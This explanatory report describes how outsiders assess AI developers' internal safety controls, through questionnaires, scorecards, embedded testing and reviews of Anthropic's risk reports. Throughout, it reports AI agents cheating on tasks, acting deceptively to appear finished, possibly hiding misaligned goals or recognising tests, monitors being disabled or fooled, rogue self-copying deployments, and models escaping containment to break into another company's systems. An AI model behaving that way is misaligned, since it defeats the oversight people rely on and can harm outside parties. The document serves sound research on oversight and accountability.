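# Outside reviews of AI developers' safety controls, by questionnaire and by testing from inside

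## What an outside review of safety controls has to establish

In an outside review of safety controls, also called an adequacy review, people who do not work for an AI company assess whether the company's measures against harm by its own AI systems are good enough. These companies develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A safety control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful actions by an AI system, such as monitoring, restricted permissions or containment in a closed-off computing environment.

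Developers need such controls internally because they use their own AI systems heavily. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it. Much of this use now involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as code and web access. According to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

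### One agent, one monitor, one person

Suppose an engineer at a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow program. The agent reads the code, edits files and runs tests. Its permissions let it change that program and little else. A monitor, a second AI model, reads the record of the agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An employee on duty opens the alert and decides whether to dismiss it, stop the agent or call the security team. If the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a system unrelated to the task, the monitor should flag the action, and the employee should stop the agent before it does damage.

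A developer that tells the public its monitoring is adequate is making several claims. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that a reviewer ask whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they flag harmful behaviour reliably, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. The developer is also claiming that the monitoring exists, and that all of this will still be true after the next change to the company's systems.

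To confirm that a safety control exists, a reviewer has to look at the running system, not just the policy. A policy document can describe a monitor that engineers have finished for one internal tool and only planned for another.

Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches the monitor. A company's agents run through many routes besides engineers' coding tools, including scheduled jobs and training environments, and each route needs a working connection to the monitor. These connections can fail without anyone noticing. In 2026, a tester working inside Anthropic found a fault that misfiled some agent traffic, making it much less likely to be monitored. A single coverage percentage can also mislead, because a monitor that covers 95% of sessions may miss the 5% in which agents have the widest permissions.

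Detection is harder to measure because the monitor raises no alert for the harmful actions it misses, so the alert log cannot show the miss rate. A reviewer can read a sample of sessions that the monitor passed as harmless, but if one session in a million is harmful, a sample of a thousand has about a 0.1% chance of including a harmful one. The practical alternative is to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches, but the result holds only for the kinds of action the reviewer thought to plant.

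Someone then has to act on the alert in time. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, selected through automated filtering and AI summaries. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people look at about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This doesn't prove that the control is weak, because most agent activity is presumably harmless and many flags will be false alarms. But while an employee opens the alert in the plain example, at Anthropic's scale software selects the one flag in 2,000 that an employee will see, so a test of the first monitor alone would leave out most of the path from alert to action. Speed also matters, because an alert that arrives an hour after the agent has used the password may help an investigation but is too late to stop the agent from using it.

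These claims depend on one another. As an invented example, if the monitor covers 90% of harmful actions and flags 80% of those, and staff stop 70% of the flagged actions in time, the company stops about 50% of harmful actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), even though no single figure looks alarming. The true result could be worse if harmful actions are concentrated in areas the monitor does not cover, which is a real possibility if an agent is trying to avoid notice.

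Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. The problem is probably worst for internal systems. Kwon and Casper point out that a product for customers has release dates and version numbers, whereas a company can retrain and reconnect an internal system continuously, so there is no natural point at which to check it again.

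### Design and operation

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem, and their terms are useful here. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies in the United States. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing internal controls over financial reporting, an auditor tests whether each control is effective in design and in operation. A control is effective in design if it would prevent or detect serious errors or fraud when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It is effective in operation if it works as designed and the people who run it have that competence and authority.

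The same distinction separates the two types of SOC 2 report, which companies commonly request from suppliers such as cloud providers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the SOC, or Service Organization Control, reports. A SOC 2 report covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016) describes both types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a specified date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. In both types, the auditor does more than take the supplier's word. A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives an example of a Type 2 test in which the auditor takes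 a sample of former employees and confirms that someone revoked their access and recorded it.

For the coding agent, a review of design checks whether the monitoring plan would catch the misuse of a password if everyone followed the plan. In a review of operation, reviewers choose a period, such as July to September, and check that each session in a sample from that period reached the monitor. They also run planted cases through the monitor and measure how long staff took to respond. A developer can pass the first review and fail the second even if nobody lied.

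*AS 2201* also ranks testing methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, observing the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again independently. Under the standard, asking staff is not enough on its own to support a conclusion that a control is effective. More testing, or testing over a longer period, produces more evidence, and the auditor should obtain more evidence for riskier controls. A control can show some deviations and still count as effective. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. For example, one planted action that passes unnoticed refutes the claim that a monitor catches everything of that kind, while a hundred catches only add support for the claim.

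The borrowed framework fits AI safety controls imperfectly. An auditor can rely on a new control only if it has been in effect long enough to test, and a developer that replaces its monitor every few weeks may never leave one in place that long. *AS 2201* also generally treats automated controls as less risky than controls that depend on an individual, as long as the surrounding computer systems are sound. That presumption is sensible for software that does the same thing every time, but much less safe for a monitor that is an AI model, because its judgement can vary with the wording of what it reads.

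### Testing a model and reviewing a company

Most outside scrutiny of frontier AI has examined models rather than developers' safety controls. In a typical evaluation, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes it, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or to find problematic behaviour. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders have usually done this through an API, a remote connection for sending inputs to the model and receiving its outputs. They learn a good deal about the model this way but very little about the company. A test might show that a model can misuse a password, but not whether anyone at the developer would notice, because that depends on the monitor, the permissions and the employee on duty, which outsiders can't examine through the API.

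The model that outsiders test may also differ from the one the developer uses internally. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. They add that internal systems may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to assess one component in isolation and treat the result as a verdict on the whole organisation.

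Timing makes the problem worse, because outside tests usually take place shortly before public release. That suits cars and toys, which become dangerous when customers take them home, but AI models can cause harm earlier, as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which evaluates frontier models, explains in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, employees can misuse it before the public has heard of it, and an agent working inside the company can pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training. A test just before release comes too late for all of these risks. METR still considered such tests probably necessary for preventing misuse by customers, but it also called for earlier tests, better internal monitoring and more disclosure about models that are not yet public.

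In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their closed-off environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Yet at the end of 2025, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), external assurance still largely did not cover risks from internal use before release. The tests done for release are themselves hurried. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, although under a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 business days or more are often necessary.

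### From early model tests to reviews of companies

METR's own work went through this change of subject. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that developed tests to give early warning of dangerous capabilities. It first published work with developers, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in March 2023. At that stage the group was testing whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, as Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. These tests measure a model's abilities, so their results would be the same however good or bad its developer's controls were.

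Some observers nevertheless took METR for an auditor. METR said publicly that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or else research collaboration. METR explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody had formally agreed to use the findings in a decision about release. It also said it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the GPT-4 tests that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version it released. By the auditors' standard, the work was limited even as a test of a model, and it did not examine the company's controls.

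For the next two years, METR's published evaluations were mostly of individual models. In October 2025 it also began publishing work on how companies assess and contain risk, and it still tests models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues similarly proposed that auditors examine a company's internal deployment, information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its public products.

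Outsiders now get evidence about a developer's controls in four main ways. In a questionnaire-based assessment, the reviewer relies on the developer's answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew partly on such answers. In a document review, the reviewer examines a risk report, in which the developer publishes its argument and evidence about how much risk its models and practices pose. The reviewer sometimes also sees the parts left out of the public version. In embedded testing, outsiders work inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff, and test the controls. In an investigation after an incident, they work backwards from something an agent did to find out which controls failed to stop it.

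## Questionnaires and public scorecards

The simplest way to find out about a developer's safety controls is to ask the developer. A reviewer can send the same questions to several companies at once, and no company has to open its systems to outsiders. But the reviewer learns only what the company knows and is willing to say. How much this matters depends on the reviewer's other evidence. METR combined company information with its own tests of unreleased models, while other reviewers have had only a survey and public documents, or only the companies' published policies.

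### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR began the pilot exercise behind this report in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An agent with access to a company's computing cluster might, for example, launch copies of itself and leave them running. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole and did not tie the work to the release of any model, so it can repeat the exercise periodically.

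Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer or action). The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used AI internally, how the company monitored that use, and the pace of progress. METR ran its own evaluations on the internal models and on public ones, and drew on public sources such as system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and test results.

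METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the disclosures. METR wrote the public report last, and the companies had no right to approve it or edit its conclusion. METR's *Featured Research* list gives its publication date as 19 May 2026.

METR grouped its findings into means, motive and opportunity. The evidence came from the companies and from METR's own work, in proportions that varied by finding.

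| Question | Evidence from the companies, public or private | METR's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | How staff used agents internally | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks |
| Motive: would agents attempt harmful actions? | Incidents, the companies' own adversarial tests, and the incentives that training created | Cheating by agents during METR's tasks |
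| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Monitoring set-ups, model architecture, statements about training, and observed cases of misleading reasoning | Performance without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, and a test of safeguards from inside Anthropic |

The finding on means has the strongest independent support. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its donors, agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. Companies could not have changed these results through careful wording, because METR tested the models itself. METR presumably still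 had to trust each company to provide its most capable models.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, private company reports and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent overstepped its instructions and how much it tried to conceal this. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, and it saw some of this behaviour itself. METR also reported that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. This second finding relies more on the companies, which can report only incidents they have noticed.

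The finding on opportunity relies most on information from the companies. METR found that monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. It also judged that monitoring an AI system's written reasoning was likely to work. Because of how they were built, none of the companies' most capable models could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it down. METR then tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and the results supported the view that the models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. An agent planning something complicated would therefore probably leave text for a monitor to read.

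A model's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks legible could weaken that connection. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally done this. METR's own experiments on misleading reasoning are also relevant, but a reviewer with access to a finished model would struggle to reconstruct everything its developer rewarded during training.

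METR tested safeguards from inside at only one of the four companies, Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had started that project separately from the risk assessment, and METR included some of its findings in the report. For Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could test the models but had to rely largely on the companies' descriptions of the monitoring around them. The direct evidence that a person could disable or fool the monitors therefore comes from Anthropic, but this does not show that the other three companies had better monitors.

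### The conclusion on rogue deployments

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to its progress report, agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

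The first half of this describes what agents could have done, and METR did not report that they had done it. The second half is reassuring only if the company investigates and treats the shutdown as urgent. It does not establish how long a small rogue deployment could run before anyone became suspicious, which depends on the monitoring that METR could examine least directly at three of the companies.

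METR writes that its broad analysis and deep access let it state this bound on risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. That seems fair for the agents' abilities. Their weakness at stealth and strategy is a large part of the reason for thinking they could not have sustained a rogue deployment, and METR tested for it. But this is also the part of the conclusion likely to become outdated soonest. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, four months after the assessment window closed, and a finding about the agents of February and March does not show what later ones could do.

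METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. It describes the first as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies with far less access. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and, on 20 April, emailed the companies a survey. The survey had 34 questions, including 16 about whistleblowing and three about internal deployment. Companies could skip questions, and the institute asked them not to share anything confidential because it planned to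 publish the answers in full.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Five of eight companies answered for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported. In the institute's announcement of that edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation a win for transparency. The survey is still a secondary source for the experts' grades, which rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

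The institute put the survey answers in the grading sheets next to the public evidence, and each expert decided how much weight to give them, so nobody can work out how many points a particular answer was worth. Taking part in the survey counted separately, because survey engagement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

Some answers also filled gaps in the public record. The institute found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring its internal AI use. In the survey, Z.ai said it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days and analyses every interaction for abnormal activity. The institute then listed Z.ai's measures against internal deployment risks among its strengths. The experts still gave the company an F for existential safety, which includes internal monitoring.

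A candid answer could also attract criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished their safety tests only after a period of broad internal use. The institute noted that this left the risks of that period largely unassessed, and recommended that OpenAI evaluate them before broad internal use begins. Companies that left the question blank gave the experts less to criticise. The institute described OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order of testing and internal use, although the published answers include another company's reply that its external tests came first.

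Even so, every company that answered scored higher overall than every company that did not. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, the respondents ranged from Anthropic at 2.66 to Z.ai at 0.88, just above Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer and scored 0.87. Answering may not raise a company's score by much, since companies with more to show also have more reason to answer.

Another reason the overall grades are weak evidence about internal safety controls is that only one of the 37 indicators is specifically about monitoring and controlling AI systems in internal use. The others include watermarking, military contracts and support for outside researchers. A company could therefore improve its grade considerably without changing its monitoring, and repairing a serious fault in that monitoring might not affect the grade.

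### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Reviewers can also score what companies have already published, without sending a questionnaire. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies in which twelve companies set out how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and supported the scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

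The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore in practices that at least one competitor had already committed to. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the combined best practices scored only 28%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development.

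The criteria most useful to an adequacy review concern thresholds. Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair a measurable sign of risk with a measurable standard for the control meant to contain it. As a hypothetical example, a company could require its monitor to catch 99% of planted attempts once a model can break into a protected network unaided, which a reviewer could test. In the actual frameworks, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it very hard to show that a company has broken its commitment.

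These scores measure what companies have written down. The researchers acknowledge that documented commitments may not match actual practice, that they scored whether commitments existed and not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. A company with a detailed policy that nobody follows would outscore one with excellent monitoring and a thin policy document. The scores are also dated, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in April 2026.

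Anthropic also came first for safety frameworks in the summer index. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for this area, although its own panel did the grading.

### What an answer is worth

A developer's answer is good evidence of its stated policy, because the company is the authority on what it claims to do. It is weaker evidence that a control exists. It is not enough on its own to show that the control works, which is also the rule under the PCAOB's auditing standard.

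Admissions of weakness deserve more trust than claims of strength, since a company has little reason to invent a fault. A reviewer can therefore take two of the companies' answers as findings without inspecting anything. OpenAI answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority when a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers unacceptable. Z.ai answered that its risk requirements were less strict for internal deployment than for external deployment.

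Answers to the same question also allow comparisons between companies, but only if the companies understood the question in the same way, and often they do not. The institute asked which independent organisations had tested each company's model, and defined independent as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI named testers including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio. When asked in a follow-up about the testers' independence, OpenAI listed only METR and the American and British government institutes as having no financial ties. Google DeepMind also named outside testers, and said that it pays for evaluations, with safeguards to keep payment separate from the results. Without the follow-up, readers would have assumed that all of these testers met the institute's definition.

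A small qualifier can have the same effect. OpenAI told the institute that its monitoring runs across "all standard internal coding agent deployments". This may be accurate, but a reviewer checking coverage needs to know which deployments count as standard. Agents in training runs or in tests of hacking ability might not.

The more serious difficulty is that the person who answers may not know that the answer is wrong. Before the tester found the fault that misfiled agent traffic at Anthropic, an employee describing the company's monitoring coverage in good faith could easily have overstated it. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it had discovered it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of some released models during training, to a limited extent. It had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Before that discovery, its staff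 could honestly have denied grading the reasoning, which is why the word "intentionally" matters in the statements that METR received about training. More detailed questions help uncover such faults only if they prompt someone to look for them.

Companies also choose what to leave out of their answers. When asked which safeguards it requires for broad internal deployment, Anthropic described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use. Z.ai selected specific safeguards from the list. Anthropic may well have the stronger controls, but a reader can't tell from these answers. Published surveys probably encourage vague answers, because precise ones give critics, competitors and attackers more information they can use.

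The information can also be out of date. The survey named Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but the companies' answers referred to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The companies were right to update the list, since the institute had asked about their most capable public models, but a careless reader could attach an answer to the wrong system. Two companies skipped the whistleblowing questions by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. This saves everyone work if it is true, but a false answer would be hard to notice.

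The institute did not independently check any of this. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. METR was better placed because it could compare some of what the companies told it with the models' behaviour, but access to the models alone could not confirm what the companies said about their monitoring.

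### The case for asking anyway

Questionnaires remain attractive because the alternatives take much more work. The institute had survey answers from five companies on two continents within about six weeks of sending its email. METR's inside test took one researcher weeks of work at a single company, which had invited the test. Most developers have never accepted such a test, and some may never do so voluntarily. A survey at least reaches them, although four of the nine companies declined to answer this one and the institute, unlike EU regulators, cannot compel them to answer.

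The institute has published four editions with largely stable indicators, so readers can see whether a company's account of itself has changed. Public comparison can also put pressure on companies that lag behind. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a safety measure, its competitors have a harder time arguing that the measure is impractical.

Written statements also stay on record after a company changes its mind. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development under certain conditions. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and the two most recent versions contain no such commitment. The institute could trace this change from the documents alone. Survey answers can be useful in the same way, especially when they include a number or a date. If a developer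 states that it keeps logs of every internal session for 30 days, a later tester with access can ask to see the log of a session from 29 days earlier.

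## Expert review of a developer's own risk report

In a risk report, unlike a questionnaire, the developer has to explain why its evidence means that the risk is low, and an outside expert can then criticise the explanation. Suppose a coding agent behaved well in 500 tests, and its developer concludes that it would not misuse a password. A reviewer could accept every result and still object that the agent may have recognised that it was being tested.

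Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own safety policy. By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's reports.

The first three reviews followed much the same process. Anthropic gave a small METR team supporting evidence and, for the first two, an unredacted copy of the report that showed which passages Anthropic planned to remove. The team asked Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel and later sent them a draft of its criticisms. Anthropic revised the report or said what it would change, and METR adjusted its review. Anthropic then checked the review for confidential information before METR published it.

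METR judged whether Anthropic had presented the evidence for each major claim clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR could therefore accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. It also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would put the report's main conclusion in doubt, and METR raised none in these three reviews.

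A reviewer who has read both the full and public versions of a report can also judge the redactions, which someone with only the public version has to guess about. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's objections.

### A correction about training

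In the pilot report, Anthropic assessed sabotage risk, the risk that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 might do this, such as undermining safety research or running copies of itself without permission. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the model was unreliable at complex tasks and could not consistently hide its reasoning on them. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

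METR's team began work in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team received the unredacted report, a draft review by one of Anthropic's internal teams, and sample data from earlier tests of the model. The team could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR also used a questionnaire, an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which is less useful to a monitor if training has discouraged the model from writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts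 of the report. METR attributed the confusion to miscommunication inside the company.

The correction also strengthened one of METR's main objections, that Opus 4 might have misaligned goals without ever writing about them. METR also doubted that Anthropic could rule out that the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

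METR could not fully verify everything it was told. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, and Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR managed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although the argument relied partly on continuity between them. METR did not test the monitors either. It considered testing them on its own collection of agent misbehaviour but decided, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, that the examples did not match what the monitors were meant to detect.

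An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed three significant and nine minor. The count fell partly because Anthropic improved the report in response, which is a benefit of the process. But readers of the final documents could not see in detail how weak the original argument had been. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the original and one of the revised version, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use its review of the original.

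### Sixteen employees

The next report concerned Claude Opus 4.6. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR considered all five redactions defensible, although it would have published part of one passage. The redacted text had little influence on its conclusions.

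Private correspondence had a more visible effect. METR dropped or downgraded several objections after Anthropic sent it information that is not in the public report, though METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that information out. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, but then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in the report's other experiments.

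METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. Many of those tests were artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as such. While measuring the models' abilities, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although it used different infrastructure and checks for cheating for the two models.

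Anthropic monitored 10% of the activity of Claude Code, its coding agent, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. METR's evidence for the review did not include a test of the monitors. METR recommended that someone try to defeat them, and two weeks later it published the results of such a test from inside Anthropic.

METR was also dissatisfied with the evidence about what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that contacting only the people with worrying answers might have pressured them to change their minds.

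Anthropic used the same survey in its broader Risk Report of February 2026, as the main support for a section on automated research and development (R&D). METR saw the survey's questions for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at zero. The survey's title and opening statement mentioned the decision it would inform, which METR thought might nudge staff towards ruling the threshold out. METR also doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately, because its earlier experiments had shown that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

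The survey results also contained a counting error. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question during the follow-up, so the correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR's March review had repeated the error, stating that all five changed their answers, even as it criticised the survey. In May, METR still had only Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations.

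### Steps missing from the argument

Anthropic's reasoning also had a gap that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating R&D in any field was very low. METR thought the early-indicator claim was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence comparing AI's progress in several dangerous fields.

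METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If AI systems did the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, the speedup could still create the dangers Anthropic was worried about. Ruling out full automation therefore does not rule out the risk. Both gaps could have remained even if Anthropic had answered every factual question truthfully.

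METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own evaluations and the months Opus 4.6 had been in public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Based only on the evidence in the original report, METR (2026) "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. The agreement is therefore much less reassuring than it seems, because Anthropic could not have known in February how the following months would go. Waiting to see what happens would be a poor way to assess a model that might be dangerous.

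The review was also slow compared with the development of new models. METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report section nor the review covered.

### Disagreement over the speed of research

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated automated R&D as "low", but less confidently than before, because the models had become too good for its best tests to measure further progress.

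METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

The November review of the section on automated R&D was more critical. METR examined the public report, a private version and other non-public data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

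The rate matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to it. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In the August report, it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

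METR published a separate study of the same question on the day of its November review. The review had started from an argument Anthropic wrote, but for this study METR spent about 11 weeks analysing internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, although it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its line.

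Anthropic's report covered the period up to mid-July, while METR's estimate was for October. The company may have crossed the threshold in between, so these findings do not show that Anthropic was wrong in August. METR also cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. The November review is a more direct criticism because it concerns how Anthropic described the acceleration in the report.

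Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. In the March review, the redactions had hardly affected METR's conclusions. With much deeper access, METR could reach a better-informed judgement, but the public had to take more of it on trust.

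### Experiments and specialist subjects

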